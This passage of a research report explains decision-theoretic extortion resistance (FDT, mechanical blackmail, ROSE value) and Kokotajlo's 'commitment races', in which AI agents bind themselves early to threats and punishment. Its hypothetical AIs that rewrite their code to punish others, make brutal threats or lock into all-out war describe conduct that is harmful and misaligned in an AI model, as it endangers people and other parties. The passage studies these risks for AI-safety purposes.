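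Gauthier's critics replied that a useful belief about rationality can still be false. He answered that comparing acts with beliefs is misleading, because beliefs have to meet a standard, truth, that doesn't depend on how people form them, while individual acts don't have to meet any similar standard. In his view, a way of deciding is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. An act is rational if a rational way of deciding selects it.

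The parties to this debate disagree about whether an act's rationality depends on what the act can still achieve or on the decision procedure that produced it. They can disagree about this even if they agree about the facts, the values and even the policy. Supporters and critics of functional decision theory, which AI-safety researchers proposed, later disagreed about the same question.

Parfit pointed out that Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards people for holding false beliefs about rationality. If such beliefs remain false despite the reward, the benefits of accepting Gauthier's theory can't show that it is true. Gauthier therefore needs an independent reason to think that an act is rational if it comes from a rational way of deciding. The reason he gave in 1994 is that a theory of rationality shouldn't defeat a person's own aims if another theory wouldn't. This will persuade anyone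 who already thinks that being rational should be beneficial, but Parfit saw no reason to expect that being rational always will be.

Gauthier's revised theory doesn't fully meet this requirement either. Rational leaders who follow it can't sincerely threaten a retaliation that would leave them with 0, so they have to accept 60 when a sincere threat would have given them 95. Gauthier acknowledged this and thought no theory could guarantee that its followers do best as judged from every point in time, because what they can reasonably expect changes as they learn more.

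## Extortion resistance in AI-safety decision theory

Gauthier and his critics were arguing about people, but the builders of an artificial agent can choose how it decides, and others may be able to copy it, read its code or predict what it will do. Anyone who can tell that it gives in to threats has a reason to threaten it. Some AI-safety researchers therefore looked for a decision theory that makes an agent extortion-resistant, meaning that anyone who knows how it decides can expect to gain nothing by threatening it.

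### Functional decision theory

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that would cause the best outcome and treats everything the act can't influence as fixed. By this standard, retaliating after a failed threat is irrational if it can no longer prevent anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, proposed a different standard in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that turns an agent's beliefs and aims into an action. An accurate model of an agent gives the same output as the agent, just as two working calculators give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048 although neither affects the other. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output that would be best if every accurate copy or prediction of its decision had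 that output too.

For example, suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact psychological twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent that follows CDT defects, because it gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so both end up with $1,000. An agent that follows FDT knows that the twin will reach the same decision, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

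A policy is a rule that assigns an action to everything an agent might observe. An agent is updateless if it follows the policy it would have judged best before learning its present situation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy. Even after such an agent receives a threat, it counts the benefit of a policy that would probably have prevented the threat.

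### Mechanical blackmail

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares took from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program to publish it, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, it stops only if the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can predict perfectly how he would respond to a blackmail letter, and she starts the program and sends the letter only if she predicts that he will pay.

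A victim who follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays, because once he has the blackmail letter, paying loses him $1,000 and refusing loses him $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she blackmails him and he loses $1,000. A victim who follows functional decision theory (FDT) reasons that if his decision function outputs "pay", she will predict this and he will lose $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she will predict that and leave him alone. He would therefore refuse, so she never sends him a letter.

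The blackmailer has to be careful because a refusal would ruin her as well. If she thinks the victim will refuse with probability *q*, her expected gain from blackmailing him is 1,000(1 − *q*) − 1,000,000*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below about 0.1 per cent. The threatener in the earlier example, who stood to gain 20 and lose 10, would threaten anyone he thought less than two thirds likely to refuse.

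Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer makes mistakes. In the table, she blackmails everyone who would pay and some people who would refuse.

| Share of refusers she blackmails | Expected loss from a policy of paying | Expected loss from a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

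The victim should refuse in the first two cases and pay in the last two. Yudkowsky and Soares say he should pay at an error rate of 0.011 per cent, but refusing at that rate would cost only $110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11 per cent.

The case for refusing depends on three assumptions:

- The blackmailer predicts accurately. With these amounts, she must mistake fewer than one refuser in a thousand for a payer. If she demanded only $1, the limit would be one in a million.
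- She acts on her prediction. If she sends letters to everyone, or would enjoy publishing the information, a policy of refusing gives no protection.
- She has not committed herself beforehand. This is Schelling's condition that obstinacy has to come first.

An agent that follows FDT therefore pays a blackmailer who would have sent the letter anyway, whereas Parfit's threat-ignorer would refuse in all four cases. This gives blackmailers a reason to commit to sending the letter without predicting how the agent will respond. The agent could discourage them by also refusing to pay them, but it would then lose $1,000,000 whenever a blackmailer had already committed.

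In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener might foresee that the target is sure to refuse and so make no threat, or the target might foresee that the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat and so give in. Baumann finds neither outcome more plausible. If only one agent can predict the other, the one that can't may have the advantage, because it can bind itself knowing that the other will see this. Schelling's travelling seller, who could send letters but not receive them, had a similar advantage.

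FDT also protects an agent against a trick that works on followers of evidential decision theory, who choose the act that would be the best news. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be good news because it would mean that she has no termites, so a follower of evidential decision theory pays.

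But paying doesn't get rid of termites. If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, someone who would pay gets the letter whenever she has no termites and pays $990 on average, while someone who would refuse gets it only when she has termites and pays the sender nothing. Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse. The sender isn't threatening to do any harm, so an agent can resist this trick and still give in to real threats, as a follower of CDT does.

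### When the letter has already arrived

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) objects that FDT gives terrible advice to someone who is already being blackmailed. Schwarz, a philosopher, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. In his example, a blackmailer will ruin the victim unless the victim makes a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again. Refusing would therefore ruin him without deterring anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, because even if people who refuse rarely face blackmail, this victim is already being blackmailed.

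Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent who follows FDT would refuse to pay even while holding the blackmail letter, and even if he knew that the blackmailer had made a mistake. They argue that being this kind of agent is advantageous. If he imagines paying, he should also imagine having been someone whom blackmailers find profitable to target.

According to another defence of FDT, which a reader described to Schwarz in 2020, the person holding the letter might be only a hypothetical person whom the blackmailer is considering, and his decision determines whether he is the real one. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defence would be stronger if the blackmailer predicted the victim's decision by running a detailed simulation of him. If he couldn't tell whether he was in the simulation, he would have an ordinary causal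 reason to refuse, because refusing might stop her from blackmailing the real victim. That reason doesn't apply if she predicts from his reputation, because there is then no simulated person he might be.

With an error rate of 0.09 per cent, a policy of refusing is $100 better on average than a policy of paying, but once the letter has arrived, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying. Both sides can accept these figures, but Yudkowsky and Soares assess the policy, while Schwarz assesses the act. Gauthier and Parfit had the same disagreement about a failed threat. FDT is closer to Gauthier's 1984 position than to his 1994 one, because the agent still refuses after learning that his policy has turned out badly.

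Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, followers of CDT do much better. Over whole lifetimes, self-interested followers of FDT may do better because they receive fewer letters. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might have reason to care about lifetimes, but adds that if someone set out to punish every agent that followed FDT, the engineer would be wise to build an agent that follows a different theory.

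Yudkowsky and Soares consider that kind of punishment unfair, and say no theory could do best in every such case. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz thinks their claim is true only on a reading of "depends" that favours FDT, since the contents of a letter that has already arrived don't causally depend on what its reader does next. Yudkowsky and Soares also leave open how to work out which other events would change if a decision function had a different output. This matters in practice because a human blackmailer who relies on gossip to guess what her victim will do may respond only slightly to how the victim actually decides.

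Schwarz would protect an agent from blackmail by changing what it cares about. In the mechanical blackmail case, a follower of CDT would refuse to pay if his pride made giving in feel as bad as losing another $1,000,000. Frank's man with the stolen briefcase had the same kind of protection. The proud agent can refuse without acting against his own values at the time, which answers the objection to the act of refusing. However, he would also refuse a blackmailer who had committed herself beforehand, and would be ruined, whereas an agent following FDT would avoid ruin by paying $1,000.

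The online forum *LessWrong* published much of the early work on these theories. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and suggests treating FDT as a form of commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they say that a follower of FDT always acts as he would have bound himself to act. A follower of CDT would pay for a device that bound him to refuse blackmail, if he could get it before the blackmailer made her prediction. Schwarz could agree that such a device is worth having and still say that a victim who never used one is free to pay the blackmailer.

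### Refusing unfair offers at random

An agent that resists blackmail also needs a way to respond to one-sided offers. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagined two agents that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They get 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by always defecting. One agent might offer to cooperate in only three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the agent making the offer 14 and the other 9.

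The second agent would rather have 9 than 8, but if it accepts 9, no other agent that can read its code has any reason to offer it 12. If it refuses everything below 12, it will fail to reach agreement with agents that honestly have a different idea of fairness, such as one that thinks the fair result is 13 for itself and 11 for its partner.

Yudkowsky's solution is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other agent also gets less than it would have from the fair one. The second agent could accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. Both then get more than 8, but the other agent gets 1 less than it would have from the fair bargain of 12 each. Yudkowsky described the rule as a descending list of outcomes that an agent would accept, such as 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98.

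Other writers, including one commenting on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior*, express the rule as a probability of acceptance. Suppose a proposer suggests how to divide 10 with a responder who thinks 5 each is fair, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. If the proposer demands 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer can expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5. In general, the responder accepts a demand of *d* above 5 with a probability just under 5/*d*.

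| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer can expect just under | Responder can expect about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

The proposer can't gain by demanding more than 5 of the 10. If he demands 6 because he sincerely thinks it fair, the two still agree about five times in six. The responder's random refusals work like Schelling's fractional threat and raise the same problem of credibility. Refusing a demand for 6 means giving up 4 for no gain at that point, so the responder has to be an agent who would really refuse when the random draw requires it.

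The rule works only if the responder has a standard of fairness that others can't dismiss as a bargaining move. Suppose he claims that his fair share is 6 out of 10, and accepts a proposer's demand for 5 with a probability just under 4/5. A proposer who only wants to maximise his own expected share would then demand 4, leaving the responder with 6. If the proposer still demands 5, the responder gets about 4 on average, which is 1 less than if he had always accepted that demand. Yudkowsky assumed that each agent already has some way to identify the fair result. *Cooperative Oracles*, a formal treatment from 2017, likewise starts by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which he doesn't feel exploited.

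In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong, who also writes about AI safety, proposed giving each agent what the *other* thinks is its fair share. If the first agent thinks 12 each is fair and the second thinks 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair, they get 11 and 12, which is better for both than the 10 and 11 they get under Yudkowsky's rule. Another commenter objected that the second agent would get 12 however little it thought the first should have, so it would have no reason to be generous. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent gets at least slightly less if its idea of fairness is more selfish.

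A target can use the same method to make threats unprofitable without refusing all of them. The mechanical blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if he refuses. If he pays with a probability just under 1,000/1,001, she loses slightly on average. A victim who gets a letter by mistake then loses about $2,000 on average instead of $1,000,000, which greatly weakens Schwarz's objection. But this works only if the blackmailer knows the probability very precisely and stands to lose a great deal. A target facing the threatener who could gain 20 or lose 10 would have to refuse more than two thirds of the time.

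### The ROSE value

A proposal from 2022, the ROSE value, tries to say what share each party should get when one of them could harm the other. Suppose a farmer controls a stream and his neighbour downstream can only offer him money. The farmer has three options:

| | Farmer | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the water** | $4 | $0 |
| **Shares the water** | $2 | $10 |
| **Poisons the stream** | $0 | −$20 |

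Sharing produces the largest total, $12. Under Nash's 1953 theory of threats, the farmer does best by threatening poison, which would leave them with a total of −$20. Sharing is worth $32 more than that, so each gains $16 by agreeing to it. The farmer ends up with $16 and the neighbour with −$4. If the poison did $40 of damage, the farmer would get $26, so he has a reason to look for a more damaging poison.

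Under the ROSE value, the neighbour pays the farmer just enough to make sharing as good for him as his best option without a deal, which is to keep the water. Keeping it is worth $4 to him, so the neighbour pays him $2, plus perhaps a cent to make him prefer the deal. The farmer ends up with $4 and the neighbour with $8. The damage the poison could do doesn't affect the payment, because the farmer wouldn't use the poison for its own sake.

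The ROSE value is less sensitive to a small change in the farmer's tastes than a more obvious solution, which would start from what he would do without a deal and split the gains evenly. Without a deal, he gets $4 and the other party gets $0, so an even split of the remaining $8 would give him $8 in total. But suppose he came to enjoy poisoning the stream, so that it was worth $4.01 to him. He would then poison it if there were no deal, and an even split from that starting point would give him about $18. The change in his tastes would gain him about $10, compared with one cent under the ROSE value.

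ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction", which is how the proposal handles games in which both parties can act. The party that moves first takes as much as it can while paying the other just enough to cooperate, and the other gets the rest of the largest possible total. A party's ROSE value is the average of what it gets going first and going second. The order makes no difference in the farmer's game.

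The proposal treats threats and warnings differently, in Schelling's sense of these words. If poisoning the stream were really worth $7 to the farmer, he would only be giving a warning, and he would get $7 and the neighbour $5. The farmer could therefore still gain by acquiring a strong desire to poison the stream, much as a bargainer in Schelling's theory can gain by acquiring unreasonable values. The proposal is called threat-*resistant* because it deals only with the power to destroy another party's payoff, and other kinds of conditional threat may still work.

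The result also depends on when the bargaining starts. Suppose a baker has spent $1 on a loaf worth $5 to a customer. If he can only hand it over or throw it away, he gains nothing by keeping it, so its price under the ROSE value is one cent. If they bargain before he bakes it, the price is just over $1.

### What separates a threat from a trade

All of these methods assume that an agent can recognise a threat. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong set out the structure of extortion to show how hard it is to tell apart from trade. An extortionist can leave a default situation alone or make a threat. If the extortionist makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extortionist decides whether to carry it out. For this to be extortion, surrender must be the best outcome for the extortionist but worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out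 the threat must also leave the extortionist worse off than either backing down or never having made it.

An example from Baumann meets these conditions. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he gives her $1,000.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Bob pays** | $11,000 | $9,000 |
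| **Alice presses the button** | $9,500 | $0 |

Paying leaves Bob $1,000 worse off than he was before the threat. But compared with what happens if Alice presses the button, it leaves Bob $9,000 better off and Alice $1,500 better off. Baumann notes that extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure in this respect. The exchange counts as extortion only because the baseline is the situation before the threat.

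Baumann suggests that the baseline could be what each agent would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. In a trade, both agents do better than this baseline. An extortionist threatens to push the other agent below it, and carrying out the threat would usually hurt the extortionist too. Suppose quiet is worth $30 to a householder, and a neighbour asks for $10 to turn down his music. The payment and the noise are the same whatever the neighbour's motive, but he is offering a trade if he enjoys loud music and would play it anyway, and he is an extortionist if he dislikes it and plays it only to get the money.

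A related test is whether the target would gain by being known to refuse. If the neighbour enjoys the music, a householder known to refuse has to listen to it, while one known to pay $10 for quiet worth $30 gains $20. If the neighbour dislikes the music, a householder known to refuse gets the full $30, because the neighbour has no reason to play it. This test suits extortion resistance well because it identifies the demands that a reputation for refusing would prevent. But the householder can't observe what the neighbour would do if the neighbour expected a refusal, and an extortionist has a strong incentive to claim that he loves loud music.

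The test also gives odd results for ordinary bargaining. Suppose a proposer demands 9 out of 10. If he would ask for only 5 from someone known to refuse 9, his demand counts as extortion, although he threatens nothing worse than no deal. If he would walk away instead, the same demand counts as a trade. Yudkowsky's responder, who refuses some demands for 6 at a cost to himself, is making a threat by Schelling's definition. A proposer who thinks 6 is fair and ignores all threats will keep demanding it. Two agents that refuse to give in to threats can therefore reach a stalemate, because each regards the other's demand as the threat. They need to agree on fairness, or at least on the baseline, before their resistance to threats can help them.

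A person can threaten one party by offering to help another. Suppose two firms have an equal chance of winning a contract worth $100. A consultant tells the first firm that unless it pays him $10, he will help the second for free, which would raise the second firm's chance to 80 per cent. His help would cut the first firm's expected winnings from $50 to $20, even though he would do nothing to it directly. Whether this is extortion depends on whether he would have helped the second firm anyway.

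Another difficult case is the law in some countries that punishes people who fail to help someone in an emergency. Baumann observes that this is technically extortion of a complete egoist, who by default would help nobody. But most people accept such a law because they expect to be better off with it, so it could also count as a trade. He suggests that people condemn extortion mainly because the practice is bad for most of them, and accept proportionate retaliation mainly because that practice is good for most of them. Like Gauthier, who judged whole policies, he considers the general practice rather than the single demand.

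An updateless agent might reason similarly about whether to make threats. Before learning its role, it might think it equally likely to be Alice or Bob. A successful threat moves $1,000 from Bob to Alice, so the agent gains nothing on average. A failed threat that Alice carries out destroys $10,500. If one threat in ten ended this way, a general practice of making threats would cost each agent an average of $525 per encounter. Baumann thinks that such an agent might therefore refrain from extortion even in Alice's position, but only if its decision is strongly correlated with those of others. If it alone refrains, it gives up what it would gain as Alice and still bears the losses from others' threats when it is Bob.

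Some recent research tries to reduce the harm from failed bargaining without first settling what counts as a threat. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how agents bargain that make no party worse off. One example is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that threats will target something it didn't originally care about.

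## Commitment races between artificial agents

A reputation for refusing threats protects an agent only from threateners who learn of it before they commit themselves, so a threatener does best to commit before learning that the target will refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI-safety researcher, argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that these incentives could draw artificial agents into a commitment race, in which each party wants to bind itself before it learns how the other is bound. He described his claims as vague and weakly held, but added in September 2020 that he thought the problem was among the most important to work on.

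### Why agents would hurry

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so it treats a deliberate threat like any other danger. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards, because they give in to credible threats, and bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. His argument has five steps:

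1. An agent that weighs only consequences gives in to a commitment it has learned of if resisting would cost more.
2. An agent that binds itself before learning of other agents' commitments can therefore get much more from those who learn of its own.
3. So each agent has a reason to bind itself early, although it would choose a better commitment if it learned more first.
4. Agents that bind themselves early don't yet know about each other's commitments, so their demands may be incompatible.
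5. If nobody can undo these commitments and the punishments are severe, the outcome may be disastrous for everyone.

Kokotajlo accepts an exception to the first step. A child who weighs only consequences may still refuse to hand over his lunch money if giving in would invite more bullying. The argument applies when the stakes are too high, or the effects on reputation too small, for this to matter.

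The fourth step resembles the stalemate between Schelling's buyer and seller, who sign binding letters before hearing from each other. In the third step, the agents also know less than they could have. They might still hurry to commit. Suppose, for example, that two AIs will share 100 units of some resource. If both think first, they settle on 50 each. If only one commits at once, the other learns of it and accepts 20. If both commit at once, their demands clash 40 per cent of the time and both get nothing. Otherwise they average 50 each.

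| | Other thinks first | Other commits at once |
|---|---|---|
| **One thinks first** | 50 | 20 |
| **One commits at once** | 80 | 30 |

Each number is what "one" can expect. Committing at once is better whatever the other does, so both do it and expect 30 instead of 50. If early commitments clashed more than 60 per cent of the time, two early committers would expect less than 20 each. An AI that expected the other to commit would then prefer to wait, and the game would become Chicken. A high risk of disaster can therefore slow the race, but only if the agents recognise it.

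Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a pot or let it grow. Both gain if they wait, but each would like to take the pot just before the other does.

### First in the order of learning

"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others and makes its own choices, not to clock time. Kokotajlo argues that an agent gives in to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses.

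For example, suppose an AI completed in 2040 binds itself to demand 80 per cent of any resource it shares, without considering what other AIs might do. An AI from 2035 predicts this before deciding on its own demand. Although the older AI decides earlier, it is responding to the newer AI's commitment, so it has to accept 20 per cent or fight.

An agent can thus weaken its position just by thinking about its opponent, because it may work out what the opponent has committed to. Kokotajlo worries most about what he calls acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never communicate respond to predictions of each other. Others may then in effect observe an agent's reasoning, so it can't bluff, and it always has an incentive to commit before thinking further.

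### Two definitions of bullying

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But one defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

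The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed their solution in 1975 as an alternative to Nash's. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than it would be with no agreement.

Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but the two rules differ in a simple case. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of computing power. The first can use all 100, the second can use at most 50, and each values every unit it can use equally. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything.

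- **Nash:** If the first AI gets *x* units, where *x* is at least 50, the product of the gains is *x*(100 − *x*). This is largest at *x* = 50, so each gets 50.
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky:** The first AI could hope for 100 units and the second for 50. They get equal fractions if *x*/100 = (100 − *x*)/50, so the first gets about 66.7 and the second about 33.3.

The second AI's limit does not change the division under Nash's rule, because it only excludes divisions that the rule would not have selected anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the second AI less because the limit lowers the most it could get. Both rules are reasonable, and economists have defended each with a short list of plausible conditions.

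If the first AI insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, they demand about 116.7 units in total. Each considers the other's demand bullying. If the punishment destroys all the computing power, the first AI loses the 50 units it could have had under the other's rule, and the second loses 33.3.

If the AIs had chosen the opposite definitions, the first would have asked for 50 units and the second for 33.3, leaving 16.7 unclaimed. They fight only if each has the definition that favours itself. This would happen a quarter of the time if each picked its definition at random, and more often if they picked the one that suited them.

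### Whether capable agents would avoid the trap

Kokotajlo expects readers to object that intelligent agents would foresee such an outcome and make better commitments. He replies that the incentive to influence others leads agents to commit early, when they know less and so may be much less wise than they will be later. For example, he says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

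Yudkowsky's rule of randomly refusing unfair demands is a more specific way to avoid commitment races, because it makes an unfair demand unprofitable however early the proposer commits to it. If every agent were known to follow this rule and to agree about fairness, none would gain by racing to commit.

But an agent that commits early has to guess whom it will meet. Suppose it thinks that one agent in ten gives in to any demand, and that the rest refuse unfair demands at random, just often enough to remove the gain from making them. If it demands 9 out of 10, it can expect 9 from those who give in and about 5 from the rest, or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4 on average, which is more than the 5 it would get by asking for a fair share. A few agents who give in are therefore enough to make an unfair demand profitable. If responders instead accepted a demand for 9 only one time in three, it would be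 profitable only if more than a third of agents gave in, but more bargains would fail when agents honestly disagreed about what is fair.

An early commitment to an unfair demand can therefore be a reasonable bet, given what the agent believed, even though it turns out badly if the other agent refuses. An agent that expects others to adapt to it may even commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own.

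Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI, unlike a person, could adopt a lifelong commitment by changing its code, and that other agents could more easily believe such a commitment. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people are. Concern for reputation may restrain them less, especially if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents. And people do make brutal threats, particularly where there is no authority to stop them.

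The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes that agents that can verify each other's decision procedures may find aggressive commitments more attractive, but they can also verify cooperative ones. Governments also punish people for making many kinds of threats, and powerful AIs might set up similar penalties, though they would have to do so before making dangerous commitments.

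A third objection is that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other foolish arguments, and so would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but doesn't want to rely on it. The objection also holds only if the argument for hurrying is always bad, but in the example with 100 units, each AI does better by committing immediately.

An agent cannot escape the race by refusing to look at the other's commitments, because refusing to look is also a commitment. In Chicken, throwing out the steering wheel has no effect on a blindfolded driver, so if both drivers are visibly blindfolded, neither gains by throwing out the wheel. But a blindfolded driver can act only on what he already believes, so if both believe that the other will probably yield, they crash.

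Bargaining also matters less if one agent is much stronger than the other, because a powerful AI can usually take what it wants from a weak one. Commitment races are most dangerous between agents that can seriously harm each other, or that can affect each other only through predictions.

### Why updateless agents may still race

An updateless agent seems to have no need to rush into commitments. It can respond to any threat, even one it had never considered, with the policy it would have judged best beforehand, so it gets the benefits of an early commitment without making one.

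An updateless agent follows the policy it would have judged best at an earlier point, and that policy depends on what it believed then. If it ignores everything it has learned since, it may act on badly mistaken beliefs, but if it takes account of what it has learned about other agents' commitments, it will give in to them as an ordinary agent would. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. On this view, agents that expect to bargain have a reason to become updateless early, and the race is about when to stop revising one's beliefs.

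Suppose two drivers play Chicken with the payoffs from the beginning of this report, under which holding course is better if the other driver is more than 50 per cent likely to yield. If two updateless drivers each start out 60 per cent confident that the other will yield, both hold course and crash. A driver who first looks and then holds course only if the other yields will never crash, but anyone who knows this about him will hold course and win.

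Learning about an opponent therefore helps an agent avoid disaster but also gives the opponent power over it. An agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. Functional decision theory does not resolve the problem either, because an agent that follows it still needs initial beliefs about how its decisions affect others, and may conclude from those beliefs that it should commit without further thought.

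Highly capable agents might still cope with this trade-off. They may find that most information is safe to learn, or that agents that stake everything on their initial beliefs soon ruin themselves. But agents that always adapt may lose their resources to those that don't, so it is unclear which kind would survive. Either way, the trade-off shows that making an agent updateless is not enough to keep it out of a commitment race.

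### Commitments that stay open to revision

An agent could instead make a conditional commitment, such as promising that when it meets another agent, the two will first agree on the facts by some procedure and then apply a bargaining rule. This would postpone questions of fact until both agents know more. But the agent would still have to specify in its promise which rules are acceptable, and the two AIs with different definitions of bullying disagreed about that.

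In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) look for a way to revise early commitments without giving up all their benefits. They focus on possibilities an agent has never thought of, such as an attitude to fairness it didn't know other agents could have. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which the agent has assigned the possibility some probability.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, who moves first but knows exactly how she will respond. Alice gets 0 if she holds course and the predictor yields, −1 if she yields while he holds course, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor yields if he foresees that Alice would hold course whatever he does, while a "crazy" predictor always holds course.

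If Alice assigns probability *p* to the predictor being crazy, a policy of always holding course is worth −10*p*, because she crashes only with the crazy type. A policy of yielding whenever he holds course is worth −1, because both types will then hold course. She should therefore be willing to yield if *p* is above 1/10.

Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always holding course, expecting the predictor to yield, but then sees him hold course and only then realizes that he might be crazy. If she is *closed-minded*, she keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given this possibility at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If her answer is one half, holding course would have had an expected value of −5, so she yields and gets −1.

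But a normal predictor can exploit her open-mindedness by holding course too, because he knows this will make her think of the crazy predictor and yield. Alice then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version in which Alice refuses to revise her policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her, but she then crashes into the crazy predictor. They show that no version of Alice can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from her revised starting beliefs. They prefer the version that can sometimes be exploited.

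Open-mindedness thus limits the damage from a hasty commitment but reduces the agent's bargaining power somewhat. It also doesn't remove the incentive to race. Macé and colleagues point out that an open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded if others respond differently to a closed-minded policy, for instance because they can predict it more easily. They don't determine when this would happen.

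### Thinking first and looking later

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted on *LessWrong* in April 2025, makes a more optimistic proposal ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that agents are not under great time pressure. An agent must commit before it looks at other agents' commitments, but it can choose when to look, so it can think for as long as it likes first.

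Two agents that do this may still make demands that overlap slightly, so the proposal includes a rule to keep the damage small. In the post's example, each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. It also commits to destroying anything above 49 per cent that the other side takes, plus half a percentage point for every point by which it falls short of its own 51. If each starts with 50, the first rule reduces both to 49. Each is then 2 points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share, which leaves both further short. The process converges on the share *x* for which

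*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

so each side ends up with 47 per cent.

The second part of the rule deters greedy demands. Without it, one side could demand 70 per cent in case the other asked for only 30. If the other asked for more, the greedy side would still keep 49 per cent, so it would lose nothing by trying.

With a small overlap, each side loses only 3 points, but the loss grows quickly. If both sides demanded 60 per cent under the same rule and tolerated only 40 from the other, each would end up with 20 per cent. If both demanded about 67 per cent, nothing would be left. The proposal therefore works only if agents who haven't looked at each other still have similar ideas of a fair share, and the agents in the example of the 100 units of computing power do not.

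Within days, the author reported two problems with the proposal. The first was that an agent thinking about what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other agent accurately. On 13 April he still thought the proposal had a 75 per cent chance of working. On 16 April he reported the second problem, a "potentially fatal flaw" involving agents that have made themselves unable to negotiate or back down, much like a rock with an ultimatum.

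An agent could add an exception to its commitment, so that it gives in to any such rock that formed without knowing about the exception. This would save the agent from some pointless fights without encouraging others to become rocks, since the exception applies only to those that didn't know about it. But if many agents reason this way, those that turn themselves into rocks without thinking about it will win, and the race begins again.

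A commenter on the post argued that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. This helps only if whoever made that decision could roughly foresee the refusal. The author thought this might be possible, because even a complex mind may decide by simple principles that a simpler mind can anticipate. He now claims only that his rule would keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

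### Surrogate goals

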